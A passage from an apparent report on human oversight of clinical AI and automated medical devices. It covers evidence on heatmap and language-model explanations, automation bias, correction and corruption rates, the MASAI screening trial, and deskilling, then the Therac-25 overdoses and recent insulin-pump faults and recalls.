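All of these methods describe the model, and a doctor may learn little about the patient from them. A heatmap over a wrist image shows which area influenced the network's output, but not whether that area contains a fracture or a normal feature misclassified as one. Feature scores have a similar weakness because, according to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 guide to evaluating explanations, the features that contribute most to right predictions may overlap with those that contribute most to wrong ones. A doctor who sees "fast breathing, low blood pressure" then can't tell from the list whether the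 prediction is right.

An explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. In a study Hildt describes, researchers trained three neural networks to recognise stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but the explanation method LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may really have relied on different regions, or LIME may have imitated some of them badly, and a doctor looking at the coloured scans cannot tell which. Sánchez adds that small changes to the input can change an explanation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

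### Tests of heatmaps

A heatmap should be most useful when it shows that a model relied on something absurd, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray instead of the lungs. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant judged two patients without AI and then six with it, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

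Without AI, their judgements were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Source of the advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and even that difference may be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even that gain would not have made up for the whole loss. Some of the heatmaps clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Most participants evidently didn't use this information.

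Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared a heatmap with a stated diagnosis. Their participants were 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, and 54 radiography students. Each examined X-rays of three injured arms or hands, first without AI, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, all from an Australian hospital.

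| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the stated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, its stated diagnosis helped participants but its heatmap did not. On images that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell by about eight points after participants saw the heatmap. Students changed their minds more often than radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3, though losses of this size may be due to chance in such a small study. Without AI, participants' accuracy was close to guessing, perhaps because 43% used a mobile phone. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well radiographers read X-rays at work.

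Dratsch suggested in RSNA's press release that showing a system's confidence might reduce automation bias, but this can help only if the confidence is reliable. For one injured patient in the study by Rainey and colleagues, the network gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

Other studies also find that heatmaps add little to the benefit of the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, so a better explanation method could exist that no one has convincingly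 shown to work.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which are easier to dispute than a coloured patch on an image, but also easier to believe. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations contained significant errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

Training in the use of AI doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations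 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with unchanged recommendations named the right diagnosis as its top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group whose recommendations contained errors.

That difference of 14 points is an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's accuracy on the cases with errors was about 29 points lower, at roughly 62%. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done worse without the course.

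*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the form of the explanation matters. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given little or no explanation.

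| Form of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, which may have made radiologists forget that the answer could be something else. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better partly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning.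 When the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

Radiologists also followed correct AI diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), which suggests that they were not checking the steps closely. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, which also limits its value as a record.

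Sometimes a language model barely helps because doctors don't take its advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. More recent studies have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures.

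GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are now well behind the best models, which give wrong advice less often and are therefore more sensible to rely on. But the errors the best models still make may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 200 good answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

### Counting corrections and corruptions

To find out whether clinicians recognise wrong advice, which an average score can't show, researchers need to record the clinician's initial answer, the software's advice and the clinician's final decision. They can then count corrections (wrong answers changed to right ones) separately from corruptions (right answers changed to wrong ones).

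Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 physicians in dermatology used answers from a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing the model's answers and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

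| First answer | Final answer | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 498 |
| Wrong | Right (correction) | 110 |
| Right | Wrong (corruption) | 23 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 105 |

Chanda and colleagues then calculated two rates, each limited to cases in which the physician's reliance could make a difference:

Uptake of right advice = corrections ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 110 ÷ 171 ≈ 64%

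Resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 31 ÷ 48 ≈ 65%

A person with perfectly calibrated trust would score 100% on both rates. Someone who always followed the software would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would do the reverse. The second rate shows how well human override works. The physicians lost 17 right answers to wrong advice. The other six corruptions must have happened when the model's answer was right, so not every corruption is a case of automation bias.

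Both rates varied strongly with whether physicians thought the citations supported the model's answer. When they thought at least one source did, they accepted 77% of correct advice, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice in only 35% of cases (8 of 23) with apparent support, compared with 92% (23 of 25) without it. The researchers did not randomly assign the citations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more generous in judging its sources. Still, physicians had reason to rely on citations, because the model was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting source and 66% of the others. Apparent support was therefore a good guide overall, though it was badly misleading in a few cases.

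Accuracy can rise even when human override works poorly. In an invented example, a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly, while the software would diagnose 85 correctly.

| Doctor's first answer | Software's advice | Patients | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 0 |

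The doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, almost the same improvement as in the dermatology study. But the doctor resists only two of eight wrong suggestions, or 25%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement, even if the 18 corrections mostly involved harmless rashes and the six new errors included a missed melanoma.

The weakness would become obvious if the software got worse. Suppose it is wrong about 28 of the 70 patients whom the doctor would diagnose correctly alone, and right about only 15 of the other 30. If the doctor accepts and rejects advice at the same rates as before, the doctor and the software agree on 42 right answers, the doctor keeps 7 more by rejecting wrong advice, and gains about 12 by accepting corrections. The doctor's accuracy is then 61%, compared with 70% without the software. With a resistance of 65%, as in the dermatology study,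 it would be about 72%.

Calculating these rates requires clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice. That takes time and may reduce the benefit of the advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis most when doctors received them before forming their own ideas. A hospital could ask for a first judgement in a random sample of cases and let clinicians see the advice immediately in the rest. It would also need to establish the right diagnosis later, for example from a biopsy.

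### Whether life-critical models must be explainable

In the invented example, a doctor who copied every suggestion would be right about 85 patients, three more than the doctor who sometimes overrode the software. Judging by the counts in the dermatology study, copying the model every time would also have been more accurate than the physicians were (87.5% against 82.6%). If a tested model is more accurate than the people who check it, one can ask why anybody needs to understand it.

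The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always used treatments it could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. On this view, careful testing of whether something works justifies its use better than a plausible explanation of how it works does. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued similarly in 2021 that people can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produces it is reliable, and that validation, expert knowledge and a record of successful use can establish this reliability.

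Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that there are other ways to achieve each of the three purposes for which people say explanations are necessary: knowing when to rely on a model, sharing decisions with patients, and holding somebody accountable. He also warns that a rule favouring simple models could reduce accuracy and so harm patients.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, however. Regulators normally require trials in patients before a drug goes on sale, while hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone had tested it independently. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy varies between hospitals and can change over time. Anyone who accepts London's argument should therefore want evidence from trials and continued checks afterwards.

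The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model is available. In a 2019 paper, she argued that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure.

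Much of this disagreement is factual, and researchers can test it task by task. Mishra doubts that interpretable models can match deep networks at reading images, because people would have to understand the images well enough to design the simpler model. Rudin's case is stronger for records of numbers and categories. If a readable formula performs as well as a neural network on a hospital's own patients, the hospital loses nothing by choosing the formula.

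Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency for a different reason, which is that practitioners can learn from it. (Savulescu was also one of Mishra's supervisors.) They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the model recommends another. She sees that the model took the patient's ethnicity into account, looks into it, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. This changes her mind, and she will know about the risk for the next such patient. With an opaque model, she would have to either defer to a recommendation she didn't understand or reject one that was probably better than her own.

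They accept that this benefit may not outweigh a loss of accuracy. They also require an explanation to closely match the model it explains, which rules out using a language model to invent good arguments for whatever another program recommends. They compare such a language model to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to justify all her decisions.

The study by Jabbour and colleagues is an obvious problem for this view, since clinicians were given explanations and did not engage with them critically. Lim and colleagues reply that the clinicians did not really understand what the explanations implied, and that Jabbour and colleagues recommend better design and training. This is a fair reply, but it makes the benefit depend on tools and training that mostly haven't been shown to work yet. For now, good test results give a hospital more reason to trust a model than a heatmap does.

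### What the MASAI trial tested

The best test of the view that reliability is enough is a Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

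Sánchez summarises three analyses of the trial. The first, a safety check of 80,033 women, found no decline in cancer detection. The second covered all participants and found that AI support raised detection while reducing the number of readings by 44%. The final analysis added interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
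|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is strong evidence in favour of using the system in that programme. Radiologists found more cancers with much less work and no increase in false alarms, without anyone having to explain the network's inner workings. The rate of interval cancers was not clearly worse, at 0.88 times the standard rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

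The benefit of finding the additional cancers is less certain. For every 10,000 women, AI support found about 14 more cancers at screening but was followed by only about two fewer interval cancers, and that reduction may be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives if they are aggressive, but some may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

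The trial also tested one product in one country. It evaluated radiologists and software together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone or how often the radiologists resisted its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong advice can badly mislead a reader, but if such advice is rare enough, a screening programme can still do better with AI, as MASAI found.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when clinicians can easily check its advice. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a few seconds, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. No trial has tested this idea directly, but other research is consistent with it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

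### Losing the skill that override needs

Whoever checks a marked spot must still be able to recognise a cancer. The first direct evidence that AI may weaken such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

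Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the AI software into routine practice, and counted only colonoscopies performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

Sánchez calls this an early signal and lists reasons for caution. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the kind of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI, although the decline remained after statistical adjustment. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Even if the decline is real, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's help, rather than become less able to see adenomas.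 In that case, a reminder might fix the problem.

Patients may still be better off overall if the software is nearly always on, since it raised adenoma detection in the trials by more than detection without it fell in Poland. But a doctor who searches less carefully will miss more of the adenomas that the software fails to mark. And if the software breaks down, the doctor will find fewer adenomas than before the hospital bought it.

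Liu and colleagues distinguish this deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. A student who always asks a language model for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Some training programmes therefore require students to state their own reasoning before they see the AI's. This also gives hospitals the unaided first judgement they need to measure calibrated trust.

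The example of the 100 patients shows why override depends on this skill. The software was wrong about 15 patients, and the doctor alone would have diagnosed eight of them correctly. Rejecting the advice and keeping the first answer could therefore correct the software's error for only those eight. If the doctor's skill fades until they can correctly diagnose only four of the 15 alone, they will get only four right even if they reject all the wrong advice and keep their first answers.

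A hospital that counts only corruptions could mistake this decline for progress. With the same 25% resistance, the number of right answers the doctor gives up falls from six to three, because the doctor starts with fewer. To notice the loss, the hospital also has to track the accuracy of first judgements, or regularly have its doctors work a session without the software.

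## Stopping a machine that treats the patient: radiotherapy and insulin delivery

A radiotherapy machine or an insulin pump acts directly on the body, so a person may have to override it during treatment, whereas a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis from software usually does so before treatment begins. To override the machine, the person must notice the problem in time, understand the machine's state, have the authority to intervene, and have a control that works. The patient also needs a safe fallback once the machine has stopped.

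The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, gave its operators almost no chance to notice or understand an overdose. Today's automated insulin systems show their users much more but depend far more on what takes over when the automation stops.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

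The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target and evened out the resulting beam with a filter. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that the electron current had to be about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated beam hit the patient.

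An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks to prevent this: circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off when the set-up was unsafe, whatever the software did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

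A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | What staff had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | The patient said the machine had burned her. The printout feature was off. |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | The display read "no dose". |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown | A striped burn appeared on the patient's hip. |
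| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | The display read "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose. |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 | The display read "Malfunction 54", and the patient moaned for help. |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | The display showed only the 7 rads from two test exposures. |

At Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software had registered the data as complete when her cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, and had begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. Because of a programming error, it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. The fault occurred only if she made the correction and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The screen then showed "e" and the turntable moved to its electron position, but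 the beam kept its X-ray settings. No part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. While staff set up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. On 17 January 1987 the operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the position for aligning the patient.

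Leveson and Turner warn against concentrating on particular bugs, and the Therac-20 shows why. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses when new students used it. The students edited the treatment data in unusual ways, and some of these editing sequences triggered the same error that killed patients in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam off.

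### Why operators pressed "proceed"

After a fault, the Therac-25 either suspended treatment, which required a complete reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key, up to five times. "Malfunction 54" caused a pause. A sheet on the machine described it as a "dose input 2" error, and the manuals at Tyler gave no further explanation. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was too high or too low.

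The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units prescribed. This reading was falsely low because the instruments that measured the dose had overloaded. The operator pressed "P", which was sensible given the information she had, and the patient received a second exposure as he was getting up to fetch help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

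She was also used to interruptions. At another clinic, a therapist counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient. Operators with this alert fatigue could turn the beam back on by pressing a key.

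After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer simply proceed. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The lower limit could not have helped at Tyler, where the operator pressed "P" only once. If "Malfunction 54" had suspended treatment, the patient would have escaped the second exposure but not the first.

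No operator could have prevented the first exposure by watching more closely. The machine cut the beam only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. A person needs most of that time to react to a signal they are expecting, and here there was no such signal. When a machine acts this fast, a human can prevent harm only before it starts or before it starts again, so protection during the action has to be automatic. In 1987 AECL added a circuit, independent of the software, that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also added a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

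### Why the diagnosis took so long

None of the hospitals had a record of what the machine had done. At Hamilton, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault and blamed a small switch on the turntable. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A physicist at Yakima later cited that claim as one reason staff there had not suspected the machine when a patient developed striped burns. They considered whether her heating pad was the cause, and X-rayed it to compare the pattern of its wires with the burns.

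After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him the company knew of no other overdoses. The machine went back into service on 7 April 1986, and four days later it fatally injured another patient.

This time the operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, and her memory served in place of an audit log. She and Hager repeated the sequence until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will, and realised that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

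The hospitals later asked for a printed audit trail, and AECL replied that the computer had too little memory for one. Leveson and Turner explain that without a record of the machine's internal state, an investigator can't tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software gave a wrong command, or a part failed to carry out a correct one. The investigator can then mistake any software error for a brief hardware failure, as probably happened at Hamilton.

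### How an automated insulin system works

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose far below that range can cause confusion or loss of consciousness, while high glucose damages the body over years. Without any insulin, acids build up in the blood within hours, a life-threatening condition called ketoacidosis.

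An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that connects them. In most current systems, called "hybrid", the program adjusts insulin by itself but the user still enters meals. Since nobody approves individual doses, these systems are close to level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

The sensor sits under the skin and typically sends a reading every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags a few minutes behind the blood. The program combines the reading with the recent trend and the insulin still active in the body to forecast the user's glucose. Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, looks 30 minutes ahead. If it forecasts a low, it reduces or suspends the steady background supply of insulin. If it forecasts a high, it increases the supply and may add a correction dose. A simple version of the calculation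 is:

Correction = (forecast glucose − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin − insulin still active

Suppose a patient's forecast glucose is 230, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 40, and one unit is still active. The correction is (230 − 110) ÷ 40 − 1, or 2 units. Control-IQ automatically gives only 60% of a calculated correction, and at most one correction dose an hour. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong reading because the program can check later readings before it gives the rest.

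Users can see their glucose, its trend and recent doses on the pump or a phone. They can enter meals, give themselves extra insulin and change some settings. Alarms warn of high or low glucose, a lost sensor signal or a blocked tube.

Users can also turn off either the automation or the pump itself. If they turn off the automation, the pump returns to delivering insulin at a preset background rate, plus any doses they request. Tandem's Mobi pump, for instance, can deliver insulin with or without a sensor or dosing program, according to its clearance from the FDA (2025). If users stop the pump, they get no insulin and have to inject it with a pen or syringe within hours, because pumps normally contain only fast-acting insulin and the body has no long-acting supply to draw on.

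### What the trials found

Automated insulin delivery improves glucose control. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found that users spent 11.75 percentage points more of their time in the target range, or about 2.8 hours a day. The time they spent with low glucose during the day did not clearly change, so most of the gain came from less time with high glucose.

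*Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* covers 37 randomised trials of seven systems. On average, users' glucose was in range 70.8% of the time in adult trials and 64.1% in trials with a mean age under 18. These figures are a poor basis for choosing a brand. The MiniMed 780G had the highest average in adults (74.4%) and the lowest in young people (59.3%), a difference probably due more to who took part than to the pump.

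Automated insulin delivery benefits even children too young to operate a pump. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial of 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ, but only from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. A two-year-old can't override the system, so a parent has to notice and respond to alarms, including at night.

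*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 22 points across ten randomised trials in type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual treatment. The one episode of severely low glucose during the automated period happened while the program wasn't running. A single case can't show that the interruption caused it, but patients still need monitoring when the automation is off.

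Trials of this size can easily miss rare faults. The ten trials that Ali and colleagues pooled had 436 people on automated delivery. If a fault injured none of them, its true rate over the length of the trials could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 436 ≈ 0.7%

That is roughly one user in 145. Rarer faults are likely to come to light only after a product is on sale.

### When the pump stops by itself

Several recent recalls concern parts meant to make insulin pumps safer. Tandem's Mobi pump vibrates to get its user's attention, and its software monitors the vibration motor. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that some software versions falsely detected a motor failure. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. By November 2025 Tandem had reported four serious injuries. Faulty speaker wiring in another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2,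 could also stop insulin delivery, and HCAM's *FDA Alert* reports 59 injuries.

A year later, certain Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026). By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of pumps in use and how long people had used them.

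A false sepsis alarm on a hospital ward takes up some of a nurse's time and attention, whereas a false blockage alarm on these pumps stops the treatment, and a user who sleeps through it gets no insulin until morning. Suspending delivery makes sense when the tube really is blocked, because insulin can build up behind the blockage and then enter the body all at once. A pump that rechecked the tube and resumed by itself would shorten the interruptions, but its maker would have to show that it didn't release such a surge.

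In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app because the app could make the t:slim X2 insulin pump shut down unexpectedly (Cardiovascular Business, *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*). The FDA relayed advice to charge the pump before going to sleep and always carry backup supplies.

Other failures leave the pump running, which makes them harder to notice. In 2026 Insulet recalled some of its Omnipod pods, small pumps worn on the skin, because they could leak. According to Webull, the FDA warned that a leak may trigger no alert, even in automated mode. Wet skin or a smell of insulin may be the only early sign. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries by 20 May, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*.

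The program can also calculate the wrong dose. The FDA describes a defect that made Tandem's software estimate the glucose trend incorrectly around a gap in the sensor data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes the agency's recall data, lists 122,958 Tandem pumps that could give an unexpected automatic correction dose.

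Even a fallback that works as designed may protect the user less than the automation did. In March 2026 Beta Bionics issued a correction for its iLet insulin pump because delayed sensor readings could switch it to dosing without the sensor. According to the FDA, the pump then continued to supply background insulin and the meal doses that users requested, but it corrected high glucose or reduced insulin for low glucose only if the user entered a blood glucose value. A user who didn't notice the switch could go to sleep expecting the pump to make these adjustments automatically.

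### Testing both machines

The table applies the conditions for a usable stop to the Therac-25 at Tyler in March 1986 and to a current insulin system.

| Condition | Therac-25 | Automated insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | No. The overdose took less than a second. | Usually, since glucose changes over minutes or hours. Sleep and silent leaks are the weak points. |
| Understandable state | No. The code was unexplained and the dose reading was wrong. | Mostly. Users see glucose and doses, but may miss a change of mode. |
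| Authority | Yes. The operator could refuse to continue, but had no reason to. | Yes for most adults. Young children depend on a parent. |
| Working control | Only before the beam came on or between exposures. | Usually, though a fault can disable the pump or cut off the app. |
| Safe fallback | Yes. With the beam off, the patient was safe from further harm. | Only if the user has insulin, a pen or syringe, and a dosing plan. |

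European law will require that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but which state is safe depends on the treatment. A radiotherapy patient can usually wait a day or go to another machine once the beam is off, although long gaps in a course of treatment carry their own risks. An insulin pump user is safe without the pump for a few hours at most. If glucose is already falling, suspending insulin is right, but insulin already in the body keeps acting, so the user also needs sugar.

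The advice in the two cases reflects this difference. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and the restriction lasted until August. In October 2025 Tandem told Mobi users whose pumps had not shown the motor fault to keep using them, update the software as soon as possible, and have a backup method of insulin delivery ready.

### When stepping in does harm

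Pressing "P" at Tyler was a human intervention, and it exposed the patient a second time. Insulin users can make a similar mistake when their glucose stays high after a dose. Suppose someone's glucose is 260, their target is 110, and one unit lowers it by 50. They take 3 units. An hour later the reading is still 250, and they impatiently take another 3. If 2.4 units of the first dose are still active, the right correction is much smaller:

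(250 − 110) ÷ 50 − 2.4 = 0.4 units

The extra 2.6 units could lower their glucose by another 130, from the target of 110 to a dangerous low. The pump's dose calculator guards against this by subtracting active insulin, and a maximum dose limits the damage from a typing error. Neither safeguard helps if the user injects the extra insulin with a pen and doesn't record it. The program then underestimates the active insulin and may deliver more.

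Designers can make the dangerous step harder than the safe one, so that a radiation beam is easy to stop and difficult to restart. AECL's 1986 corrective plan made all the numbered malfunctions suspend treatment and added a shutdown circuit that only administrative staff could reset. Earlier, when operators complained that typing in the treatment data took too long, the company had done the opposite for convenience, letting them copy values by pressing the return key. Rapid presses of that key later played a part in several of the accidents.

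People also need to know why a restriction exists. After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and seemed to present the inconvenience to operators as the greater problem. A hospital that read only this letter might well have put the key back into use.

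Stopping insulin and continuing it can both be dangerous, so a pump can't simply make one easy and the other hard. It can let users suspend delivery at once, since their blood sugar may be falling too low, and then remind them repeatedly until they restart it. For a large extra dose, it can show how much insulin is still active and require confirmation. Too many reminders would recreate the problem at Tyler, where the operator had seen so many harmless stops that she restarted the beam out of habit.

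## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

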